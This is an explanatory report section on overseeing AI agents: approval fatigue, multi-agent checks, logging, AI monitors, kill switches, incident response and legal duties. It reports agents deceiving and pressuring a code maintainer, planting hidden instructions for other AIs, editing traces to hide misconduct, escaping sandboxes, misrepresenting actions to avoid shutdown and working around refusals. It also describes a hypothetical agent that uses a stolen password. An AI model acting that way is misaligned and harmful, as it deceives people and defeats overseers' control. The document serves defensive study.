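Speed is mainly a problem for a person on the loop, like the employee who has seconds to save forty customers. An agent that has to wait for approval can't act before the approver responds, but its requests pile up and put the approver under pressure to clear them. Some approvers will start clicking "yes" without reading, which security researchers call approval fatigue.

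The approval workload grows with the number of agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) says companies will soon deploy them by the thousands. Even at 17 approvals each per day, a thousand agents would produce 17,000 daily requests, enough to occupy more than a hundred people full-time at three minutes per request.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) tested how well people judge such requests, using agents whose actions sometimes went beyond the task. Participants who decided on actions one by one saw 238 prompts for overreaching actions in total and approved 96 (40.3%).

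Approval therefore stopped about 60% of the overreach that people saw. That is much better than nothing, but a mail server block that let through 40% of forbidden messages would be considered broken. The approval rate comes from an exploratory analysis, and approval could work better or worse in a real workplace. A shop employee knows the customers better than a participant knows an invented task, but may also have many other requests waiting.

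*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weak user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval, which programmers call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

In 31 of the reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. (A few reports had both problems.) A prompt might show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation. Approving it runs whatever the script contains, which the user can't see from the command, however carefully they read it.

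These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely write a report when an approval prompt stops a mistake. They do suggest that many failures happen before anyone reads a prompt, so an organisation checking whether its approvals work should first find out whether its staff have switched them off.

Repeated approval is also poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. This matters because some products, such as the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex, let users approve an action either once or for a session or longer. A tired user may pick the longer option to stop the interruptions, and the agent then keeps the permission after the user has forgotten about it.

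Human review can also work. In an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer noticed and refused.

That maintainer was better placed than the employee at the bicycle shop, because reviewing code was already part of the job and the maintainer knew enough to recognise a bad change and had the authority to reject it. The incident also shows that an agent may try to influence the person who approves its actions. The employee's screen should therefore take facts, such as how many records the agent wants to delete, from the harness rather than from the model's explanation. ICAEW suggests training staff for their particular roles, with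 examples of how AI might come up in their daily work. An example for approvers could be a persuasive request that they should refuse.

### Making approval more effective

The simplest reply to the objection is to ask people for approval less often. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of using AI models in cyber defence, describes teams that gave models narrow tasks within a larger process and kept a human expert in the loop "on anything that mattered". When tasks are narrow, ordinary software determines most of what happens next, so the expert has fewer decisions to make and can spend more time on each.

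People also need to see what an action would do before they approve it. A useful prompt for the bicycle shop would give details missing from the command itself, stating that the deletion is permanent and covers 600 customers, that 40 of them have different addresses from their supposed duplicates, and that 12 have open orders.

Sometimes an action is harmful only because of what came before it. For example, an agent might copy the customer list into a shared folder, which it is allowed to do, and then ask to give a supplier access to the folder, which is also routine. Together, the two steps give the supplier the whole customer list, but an employee who sees only the second request has no reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and the relevant policy, and shows what the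 steps would do together. A chronological log can contain the same facts, but the employee would have to connect them unaided.

After a person refuses an action, the agent also shouldn't bring about the same harm another way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. A different approach is fine if it avoids the reason for the refusal. But if an employee refuses to let an agent delete 600 customer records and the agent overwrites them with blanks instead, the data is still lost. The Five Eyes agencies recommend prioritising reviews of cases where a person has denied an action, which should help to catch such workarounds. Having the harness pause the task after a serious refusal would be safer still.

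Reversible actions need less approval. The shop could have the database hide deleted customers for 30 days before erasing them, so an employee could restore the forty customers during that time. The 600 deletions would then need no approval, and someone could check a sample each week. This works only if the agent doesn't have permission to erase the hidden records early. ASD and its partners recommend ways to review and reverse an agent's work after it finishes, as well as approval beforehand. However, sending a customer list to a stranger can't be reversed.

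Organisations can also set limits in advance, so that the harness blocks some actions without anyone having to review them. The shop, for example, might prevent the agent from deleting the record of any customer with an open order. Such a limit works the same way throughout the day. But it works only if the rule is good, and the August experiment suggests that ordinary users often don't write good rules.

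Some participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* wrote their own permission rules before the agent started. Among the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions one by one. Only 16 of the 94 were in the group that wrote rules, but the result was similar after the researchers recruited more. The rules could also refer an action back to the participant, and participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions referred to them. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40.3%, because it covers only referred actions.

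The result is a warning for small organisations that buy an agent and write its rules themselves. The shop's owner would probably do better to start with the supplier's strictest settings and loosen them one at a time than to write rules from scratch. The result doesn't undermine limits that a competent designer sets and tests, such as those the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

### Agents that approve other agents' actions

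The Five Eyes agencies also propose having agents check each other to reduce people's work. Several agents would have to agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a high-stakes action would also need a person's approval. At the bicycle shop, three agents might have to agree on a £60 refund, while deleting customer records would also need the employee's approval.

The agencies also suggest separating agents' roles, with clear boundaries between an "Orchestrator" that coordinates the work, a "Reader" that takes in information and an "Actuator" that carries out actions. An attacker who misleads the agent that reads customers' emails then can't use that agent alone to issue a refund.

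As with layers of isolation, the protection depends on the agents failing independently. Suppose a false refund request fools each agent one time in ten. It would fool two independent agents only 1% of the time. But if 60% of the requests that fool one agent also fool the next, the chance of fooling two is

0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%.

The extra agent still helps, but much less than an independent one would. If all the agents run on the same model and read the same email, they may nearly always fail together.

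The 60% figure is consistent with Gray Swan's public competition, where many attacks that succeeded against one model also worked on others. Agents bought from different companies may therefore be only partly independent of each other.

Agents may also influence each other. In Vaid's experiments, agents were far more likely to cheat if a neighbour did. An agent that sees that two others have approved the refund may go along with them, so it is safer for each to decide before seeing the others' answers. The Five Eyes agencies recognise part of this danger, warning that a single compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms", but they don't explain how the consensus they recommend would withstand such an agent.

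They also leave open how many agents must agree and whether they must be unanimous. If a majority of three is enough, an attacker has to fool two. Requiring unanimity makes the check harder to defeat, but any one agent can then hold up a genuine refund. An organisation can make the checkers more independent by giving them different information. One agent could compare the request with the order history, and ordinary code, which the wording of the email can't influence, could check that the refund goes back to the card the customer paid with.

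The employee added to review high-stakes actions is more independent of the agents than another agent would be, but may check less carefully after seeing "approved by three agents" above the button. The shop could hide the agents' verdict until the employee has decided, but the employee would then miss a useful warning if an agent had objected.

### Who is responsible for an agent

An approver needs the authority to refuse, and somebody has to take responsibility for the agent as a whole. In May the NCSC listed five questions that an organisation should answer before it connects an agent to real systems or data. A bicycle shop with twelve staff might answer them like this:

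| Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Who owns the agent? | The operations manager |
| Who approves its access? | The shop's owner, with advice from the IT contractor |
| Who monitors its behaviour? | The head of customer service, with a deputy for holidays |
| Who reviews incidents? | The owner and the IT contractor |
| Who can stop it? | Anyone on shift |

The operations manager wants the agent to get through its work and might be tempted to give it too much access, so it helps to have someone else approve the access. But a delay in stopping the agent could do more harm than a false alarm, so it is better if more people can stop it, provided they know how.

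In its August advice, the NCSC asks for named individuals or groups to be responsible for agent activity in higher-risk uses. Mascellino reports that the NCSC also wants them to be able to intervene when an agent behaves unexpectedly. A group can cover nights and holidays, but its members may each assume that someone else is watching unless a rota names one person for each shift.

Putting someone on a rota to supervise an agent achieves little if that person has reasons not to intervene. The NCSC wants the responsible people to be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". If the shop judges its head of customer service by how quickly customers get answers, every pause for a doubtful request counts against her. The owner could exclude those pauses from the figures and make clear that nobody will get into trouble for stopping the agent by mistake.

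ASD and its partners ask organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors the system causes. Without such a policy, blame may fall on whoever clicked "approve", since that person's name is in the log. The NCSC says more broadly that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences. At the bicycle shop, managers make most of those decisions before any employee sees a prompt. They also chose the approval screen, so much of the responsibility is theirs if an employee approves a command that nobody could have understood from it.

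## Monitoring, shutdown and incident response

Some harmful actions will get past an agent's permissions, its sandbox and the person who approves its requests. The organisation then has to notice the problem, stop the agent, tell the people affected and repair the damage. Noticing the problem may be the hardest part. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) contained several misbehaving agents within about an hour of the first alert, but the misbehaviour had begun three days earlier, according to its *Incident Report*.

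Suppose a small tour company has an agent that books museum visits. One Friday night, a museum's website has no places left for a group of 40. The agent finds a museum employee's password in an old email, logs in to the museum's booking system and cancels a school's visit to free the places. No attacker has manipulated the agent, and the company asked it only for tickets.

The table compares what three sets of advice recommend at each step.

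| Step | Five Eyes guidance | NCSC interim advice | US October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | All operations, including tool calls and reasoning | Transcripts, plus access, proxy and network logs | Collect, retain and analyse evidence |
| Protect the record | No write access for agents | Immutable logs where possible | Secure and validate the monitors |
| Watch | Automated alerts or pauses, with human review | Near real time, as part of security operations | Monitor for unexpected activity, and not with AI alone |
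| Stop | Stop when uncertain, but keep partial function after a failure | Halt at once, and cut network and model connections if necessary | Block, contain or terminate quickly, under a written policy |
| Tell | Share threat information with partners | Make agents traceable by outsiders | Affected parties, government and the public |
| Restore | Return to a known-good version | Not reported | Strengthen containment before restarting |

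### The ten American practices

The US October guidance deals with incidents most fully. NIST, NSA and CISA list ten practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** design and implement technical controls (practice 1), and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond (2).
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity (3), and validate and secure the monitors (4).
- **Respond:** collect, retain and analyse evidence (5), and mitigate and shut down undesired activity (6).
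- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work (7).
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties (8), notify government (9) and share information publicly (10).

Much of the work comes before anything goes wrong. The agencies want organisations to write a policy that sets a response for each of several defined scenarios, and to build software that enforces it automatically. For example, the tour company could have the software disconnect the agent from the network if the agent uses a password the company never issued. The agencies also recommend agreeing on warning signs and severity scores, running drills, and opening a channel through which outsiders can report problems. A small firm can manage a one-page policy, an annual drill and a monitored email address, but will probably depend on its supplier for automatic enforcement.

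The American agencies distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its data. Friday's break-in is a control incident for the tour company and a cybersecurity incident for the museum. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

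The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If the agent had planned to use the employee's password and a proxy had blocked the login, that would have been a near-miss. It would be worth recording because it would reveal the same weakness without harming the school.

The US agencies issued one document, although news coverage from 16 and 20 October might suggest two. Johnson's 16 October article quotes two passages that appear word for word in the ten practices. NSA (2026) announced the practices under the same title on 20 October, and *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) covered them that day.

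In the announcement, the NSA encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, although the document is primarily for those that train or test highly capable agents. The announcement also describes control incidents as actions "outside of the user's intent", which seems to include an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, but the document excludes those cases.

### What to record

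An organisation investigating a strange login needs two kinds of record. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to keep the agent's transcripts and traces, which contain the model's text inputs and outputs and the steps the agent took. The NCSC also wants them to keep logs from the surrounding sandbox, including access logs, proxy activity and network traffic.

The transcript should show that the password came from an old email, which the network log can't show. The log can confirm that the agent connected to the museum's staff page at 11:40 on Friday night. The company needs the log because the agent's own account of its work may be false or incomplete.

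ASD and its partners have an even longer list, covering user prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions, actions and every change to an agent's identity or privileges. They also want a single log of the exchanges between agents, which would help when several agents each handle part of a decision. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the British agency wants organisations to be able to attribute each action to a particular system or user.

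An agent that can delete firewall logs can also delete the record of what it did, so the agencies want to prevent agents from altering logs. ASD and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. The NCSC wants immutable logs where possible. A logging service can provide these by accepting new entries but blocking changes and deletions, even by administrators. This also protects the record from an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password, which denying the agent write access does not.

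Neither measure ensures that log entries are accurate. If the agent writes its own entries, the service will preserve any false ones. The harness or a proxy should write the entries instead, since either can record a request without relying on the model's description of it. The company should also decide in advance how long to keep the logs, because transcripts will contain customers' names and travel plans.

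### When logs grow too large

The Five Eyes agencies recommend comprehensive logs but admit they can be hard to use. They say that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make the logs very big, and that the contents are often repetitive, loosely structured or of little use for oversight.

Much of the repetition comes from how a harness works. It usually sends the model all the earlier text again at each step, along with the latest tool result. Suppose each step adds 2,000 words and a task takes 50 steps. If the harness logs the whole input every time, the log for that one task contains

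2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 words.

If the company logs only the new text at each step, the log contains 100,000 words. No information is lost as long as the company can put the pieces back together in order and the log records every point where the harness compressed older text.

ASD and its partners recommend "storage-efficient logging methods" but don't describe any. Slightly more helpfully, they recommend making tool results readable by people and logging which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved. The tour company could keep a short list of these actions for its staff to read and a full transcript for investigations. A transcript of even 100,000 words is about as long as a novel, and the agent may do hundreds of tasks a week, so people will read very little of the full record.

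### AI monitors

Software has to do most of the reading, and some of that software can be simple. A rule that raises an alert whenever the agent opens a website for the first time would have flagged the museum's staff page, if it was on a separate site. The rule doesn't need an AI model, and no text in an email can stop the alert. But it can't detect misuse of a site the agent has already opened.

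An AI monitor is a model that reads an agent's transcript or actions and flags anything suspicious. It can flag a booking agent that uses a museum employee's password without good reason, even if nobody wrote a rule about passwords. It can also be wrong, and another model's persuasive explanation may mislead it.

False alarms are a problem even for a good monitor because serious misbehaviour is usually rare. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks and goes badly wrong in five. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will produce four real alerts and about 100 false ones, and will miss the fifth bad task. Someone has to read about 26 alerts to find each real one.

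ASD and its partners recommend using software to compare an agent's behaviour with rules or its usual pattern, and to trigger an alert or a pause when the behaviour deviates. They also recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and running several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against the system's logs. They say people should approve high-impact actions, be able to watch an agent live and interrupt it, and review its logs alongside the automated analysis.

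The American agencies put more emphasis on the danger of depending on AI. Johnson reports that they caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model under test. The passage he quotes is about testing safeguards, but the same concern applies to monitoring, and under practice 4 organisations should validate their monitors. They can do this by mixing a few transcripts of known misbehaviour with ordinary ones and counting how many of the known cases the monitor flags.

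The two positions are compatible, since neither group of agencies rejects AI monitors or wants them to work alone. The emphasis probably differs because the industry already used automated monitors heavily by the time the American agencies wrote. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models in test environments, because there was too much data for people to read.

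The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This is another reason to use some checks that don't depend on one AI model reading another's text. The tour company might sensibly combine fixed rules on the network and accounts, an AI monitor on the transcripts, and a person who reads every serious alert.

### Pulling the plug

The NCSC says an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately when somebody detects or reports an incident. Turner says this may take more than stopping the AI process. The NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the model.

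The extra controls matter because an agent's work can continue after its harness stops. The agent may have started a program that runs on its own, or a sub-agent on another machine. The table shows what each control would do at the tour company. The NCSC names the first three controls, but not the last.

| Control | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harness | New tool requests from that agent | Programs and sub-agents it has already started |
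| Block the network | Contact with the museum and other outside sites | Changes to files on the agent's own computer |
| Cut the connection to the model | New decisions by every agent that uses the connection | Programs that no longer need the model |
| Cancel the agent's credentials | Use of the company's accounts | Use of the museum's password or of accounts the agent created elsewhere |

Someone at the company should be able to use all four without the agent's cooperation, since ASD and its partners warn that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. Staff should also try the controls before they need them, because an employee who first looks for the network setting during an incident may lose an hour.

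If the company shuts down the agent by wiping its virtual machine, it may lose the files that show what the agent did. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises the American response stage as collecting and analysing evidence and "then" shutting down the activity. A company that followed that order literally would leave the agent inside the museum's system while the company read transcripts. The American document itself gives no such instruction in its overview, and its first practice is to have ways to block or terminate an agent rapidly. If the company stores logs on another machine, it can stop the agent at once and still have most of the evidence.

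According to Johnson, the American agencies also recommend shutdown policies that define when a company should take a model or test offline, and they want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project after hearing about the risks. An emergency stop shouldn't wait for an executive, but the restart can, because a few hours' delay in booking tickets does much less harm than a second break-in.

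### Stopping completely or keeping partial function

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person in uncertain situations. In the same list, they recommend that it "maintain partial functionality even if some functions fail". These recommendations are hard to follow together, and the agencies don't explain when a failure should stop the agent and when it should only reduce what the agent does.

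The recommendations suit different kinds of failure. If a coach company's timetable service goes down, the agent can't book coaches, but it can safely keep sending guests their itineraries, because the business running the agent knows what has failed and has no new reason to distrust the agent. But if the agent has just used a stolen password, the fault lies in the part that makes all the decisions. The business doesn't know what else the agent might do, and should stop it from sending itineraries too.

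Stopping an agent can also do harm. If the tour agent were stopped after cancelling one coach but before booking its replacement, 40 people would be left at a station. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend their systems excessively if they can't tell how far an AI incident extends. It therefore assesses systems in its AI incident response framework by observability, meaning how well people can see what the system is doing, and controllability, meaning how well they can contain it.

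Good records can let a company shut down fewer agents. If the logs clearly show that one agent used the password and had no contact with the others, the others can probably keep working. Without logs, the company has to stop them all. Either way, it needs a list of unfinished tasks and someone who can finish them by phone.

### Making an agent traceable by outsiders

The museum may notice the break-in before the tour company does, but it can only contact the company if it can work out whose agent was responsible. This can be hard because an agent's traffic often looks like that of any other program on a rented server. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for third parties to attribute, and Turner mentions two emerging ways to do so.

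The first way uses the numerical address an internet connection comes from. A reverse lookup turns that number into a name, so the museum's administrator might find that the login came from "booking-agent" at the tour company's web domain. The administrator should also check that the name leads back to the same number, because whoever controls an address can choose the name attached to it. The second way is to put identifying details in the agent's messages, such as the company's name and an address for complaints. This is easier to set up but also easier to fake.

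Both methods work best for agents that cause trouble openly. They help much less if an agent disguises where its traffic comes from, unless the company's network blocks every route except its own gateway. They are also of little use if nobody reads messages to the complaints address at the weekend. The American practice of opening a channel for outside reports fits well with the British advice, since a museum with a complaint needs both a name to contact and somebody who will answer.

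ACS gives none of this advice to people who install OpenClaw at home, and most of them could manage without it. An agent that only manages a household calendar is unlikely to cause problems for strangers, but one that can browse the web or send email could. The owner of such an agent could at least have it sign its messages as an AI agent.

### Restoring service

The tour company has to repair both the agent and the damage it did. ASD and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to "known-good agent behaviours". The company might restore last month's model, tools and memory file. This helps if a recent update or a bad note in the memory caused the problem. But last month's agent may have behaved well only because it never encountered a sold-out museum, and it could still find the same password in the same email.

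Practice 7 of the American guidance is more useful in that case, because it tells organisations to strengthen containment before an agent resumes. The company could limit the agent to museums' public ticket pages, search its mailbox for other passwords and run the Friday task again in a test environment. It should also look for anything the agent left behind, such as scheduled tasks, new accounts or notes that a later agent might read.

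Rolling back the agent doesn't restore the school's museum booking. Only the museum can do that, so the company has to tell it exactly what the agent changed. The museum also needs to change the password and find out whether the agent opened anything else.

The Five Eyes agencies refer investigators to Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method from MIT for finding causes across a whole system. Investigators would learn little from finding only that the agent misbehaved, so they would also ask why a museum's password was in the mailbox, why the agent could reach a staff login page and why no alert went off over the weekend.

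### The incident of 28 July 2026

The incident at AISI, the British institute, is a good test of this advice because AISI published its own mistakes in some detail. It was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

The most serious incident was an attempt to get malicious code past an open-source maintainer using fake identities. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left. The attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

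Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. About nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the difference between the models is less informative than it looks.

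The institute noticed because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The response then went quickly:

1. Within minutes, the team running the test began to review the agent's activity and found the malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.
2. The institute declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models.
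3. Within an hour of the alert, staff had terminated every run and isolated the machines.
4. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading.

The institute's response was close to what the NCSC would ask for three weeks later. It stopped the processes, isolated the machines and cut off access to the models. It also had transcripts, which both software and people reviewed. An organisation needs such records of its own because public traces alone can be misleading. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

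The weaknesses were in prevention and detection.

| Safeguard | Position on 28 July | What the institute announced |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | Open access, so that agents could download tools | Fine-grained controls, with any internet access justified in advance |
| Live monitoring of the test | None built for the purpose | Monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen |
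| Clear limits in the instructions | No specific ban on misusing the internet or deceiving people | Extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable |
| Developers' cyber classifiers | Deliberately off, to measure full ability | No change |

Network limits would probably have made the most difference, because all 19 actions needed the live internet. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in its other tests. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

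A written ban might also have helped, though its effect is harder to estimate. The institute had thought models with alignment training did not need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, which may have pushed it towards breaking them. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

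The institute could not have followed the NCSC's interim advice or the American practices, since neither existed in July. The Five Eyes agencies had recommended live monitoring in May, but for organisations deploying agents rather than laboratories testing them with safeguards off. The institute cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions. It can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

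The institute told GitHub before publishing, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left and notify users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties and is arranging an independent review by METR. These steps match the American practices on reporting fairly well. Those affected would have found it harder to trace the activity, because the agents used invented identities and disguised their traffic, and the NCSC's reverse lookups would have helped them little.

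No agent broke out of its sandbox in this incident, unlike in the summer's escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but those escapes raise the same concern about detection. Johnson reports that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Such a wide range suggests that nobody has counted them, and that some companies may lack the records to do so.

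### Whether the American practices neglect victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the October practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells detection and incident response for cloud systems and stands to gain customers if more organisations see themselves as potential victims. Readers can easily check the criticism against the document.

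It is partly right. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and possibly for those that deploy them, and the museum does none of these. All ten practices are tasks for the organisation responsible for the agent, so an administrator at the museum it attacked would find little in the document about what to do next.

But the document also recommends that organisations create channels for receiving information from affected third parties, and it lists coordination with affected parties as a separate practice. If the tour company followed both, the museum would have someone to call and could expect to hear what the agent had done. The practices are voluntary, though, so this help depends on the tour company, and the museum has to identify the company first.

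Victims can also use other American advice. CISA's alert of 30 November is for organisations facing attackers who use AI agents. Zurier reports that the next day the FBI promoted Countershift, a six-step approach meant to help organisations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions. Both are about malicious attackers, but a museum that finds an unknown agent in its booking system can't tell at first whether a criminal or a tour company sent it. In either case, the museum should change the password, check what the agent accessed and keep its logs.

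The advice for victims barely covers what happens once they learn that the intruder was somebody's misbehaving agent. The museum would then want an assurance that the agent had stopped, and the transcript, which might show whether the agent copied visitors' details. The tour company might hesitate to hand over the transcript because it is full of its own customers' data.

NIST has acknowledged some of the gaps. In May 2026, before the summer's incidents, it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Work in these areas would help the tour company and its supplier settle who does what, but the list doesn't mention outsiders like the museum, which had no part in developing, deploying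 or using the agent.

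## Who must follow the advice and what it leaves out

None of the advisories on AI agents creates a legal duty by itself. A company can legally ignore any safeguard in the Five Eyes guidance unless a statute, regulator or contract separately requires it. Governments, regulators and customers have made older cybersecurity advice binding in this way, but there seems to be no public case yet of this happening with advice on agents.

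### How voluntary advice can come to bind

An advisory gains legal force when another body adopts or relies on it. For each route, the table gives an example from earlier cybersecurity practice and a possible equivalent for agents.

| Route | Where it has happened | What it could look like for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Order to government departments | A 2017 executive order told US federal agencies to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary for companies | A government tells its departments to run agents only in sandboxes |
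| Procurement | Since 2014 the UK has required a Cyber Essentials certificate for some government contracts | A ministry buys only agents that can have their own identity |
| Sector regulator | British regulators of essential services use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework to assess operators | A water regulator asks how a company limits its agents |
| Court | In 2015 a US appeals court cited a government guidebook in a case about data breaches at the hotel group Wyndham | A court asks whether a company knew that its agent needed limits |
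| Insurer | In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy, saying the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor login | An insurer asks whether a person approves an agent's payments |

In the Wyndham case, the hotel group argued that it had no fair warning of what security the law required. The court replied that the Federal Trade Commission had published a guidebook years earlier that advised against many of the practices in question. The guidebook didn't state any specific legal requirements, but it helped show that Wyndham could have known its practices might break the law.

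A court could use the Five Eyes guidance in the same way. ASD and its partners state in a disclaimer that their material is general, that it isn't legal advice and that they accept no liability for losses. This protects the agencies from claims by a company that followed the advice and was still harmed. It probably wouldn't stop a court from treating the guidance as evidence that the dangers were well known by May 2026. A company could respond that the agencies themselves called the relevant standards immature.

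The US October guidance would be fairly easy to adopt formally because NIST, NSA and CISA attach Cybersecurity Framework codes to most of their technical controls. For example, limiting an agent's access has the code PR.AA-05. A federal auditor who already checks that item could use the guidance to decide how it applies to agents. The recommendation to give agents clear instructions has no code.

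Vague advice is harder to turn into a rule than specific advice. An inspector can quickly check whether each agent has its own account, but a contract that allows agents only "low-risk" tasks would have to define "low-risk", because the Five Eyes agencies don't.

### The British code and the European standard

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code is voluntary and has 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body, then developed it into EN 304 223, the standard the NCSC pointed readers to in May.

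ETSI standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A hospital buying an agent can therefore ask for conformity with EN 304 223 in the contract, and an assessor can check each requirement. If the supplier signs and then fails to conform, the hospital has a legal claim, even though neither the code nor the standard is law.

The standard covers every kind of AI system, so a buyer who wants a particular level of network isolation would probably still have to specify it in the contract. Meeting the standard is also not enough to show that a product complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, meeting a standard creates a presumption of compliance only if the European Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

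### What existing law requires

Organisations can have legal duties when an agent causes harm, even if no law mentions agents. For example, if an agent at a large water company wrongly shuts down a pumping station and cuts off water to thousands of homes, the company may have to report the incident. The deadline depends heavily on where the company operates.

| Place | Main rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
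| Taiwan | Incident rules under the Cyber Security Management Act | One hour after discovery |
| European Union | NIS2 directive, applied through national laws | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| United Kingdom | Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | 72 hours |
| United States | CIRCIA reporting rule, not yet final in November 2026 | 72 hours once in force |

Taiwan's law is stricter than the five ACS safeguards. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at Lee and Li (Tseng, Chen and Kai, 2026), describes separate government guidelines on AI in critical infrastructure. These recommend risk categories and require suitable protections. The use of AI may be prohibited where no effective protection exists. A Taiwanese water company could therefore be barred from connecting an agent to its pumps, even though ACS excludes no task.

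Taiwan also has an AI Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026. Tseng and colleagues say it mostly states principles and imposes no specific requirements, but lets authorities write further rules. The Act also calls for the Ministry of Digital Affairs, ACS's parent, to create a framework for classifying AI risks. The ministry could build some of the ACS advice into that framework.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including drinking water. It requires them to manage security risks with measures such as access control and supplier security. Its definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, so an agent's own mistake can count. BSI's papers are voluntary, but a German water company has more reason to read them because BSI also supervises organisations under Germany's version of the law. The UK's NCSC advises but doesn't regulate.

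The American reporting rule has been delayed repeatedly. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, and CISA expected to finish the rule by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule would also require companies to report ransom payments within 24 hours. In November it was still waiting for White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). CISA has added details from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its incident reporting form. These should help a company describe an intrusion, but they may not suit an incident caused by the company's own AI agent, such as one that turns off pumps.

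American definitions raise a similar problem. The October guidance quotes the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that endanger a system "without lawful authority". An event caused by an agent with permission to control the pumps may not clearly meet that test. The definition also includes violations of security policies, so the case is clearer if the company has written down what its agents must not do.

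China's restrictions on OpenClaw had force mainly because they went to state-owned employers, such as banks, whose staff must obey a workplace ban. The industry ministry's published text only recommends precautions.

### American promises without a statute

The US government introduced three voluntary measures for AI developers within about three months. In August it completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, and the practices for handling agent incidents followed in October.

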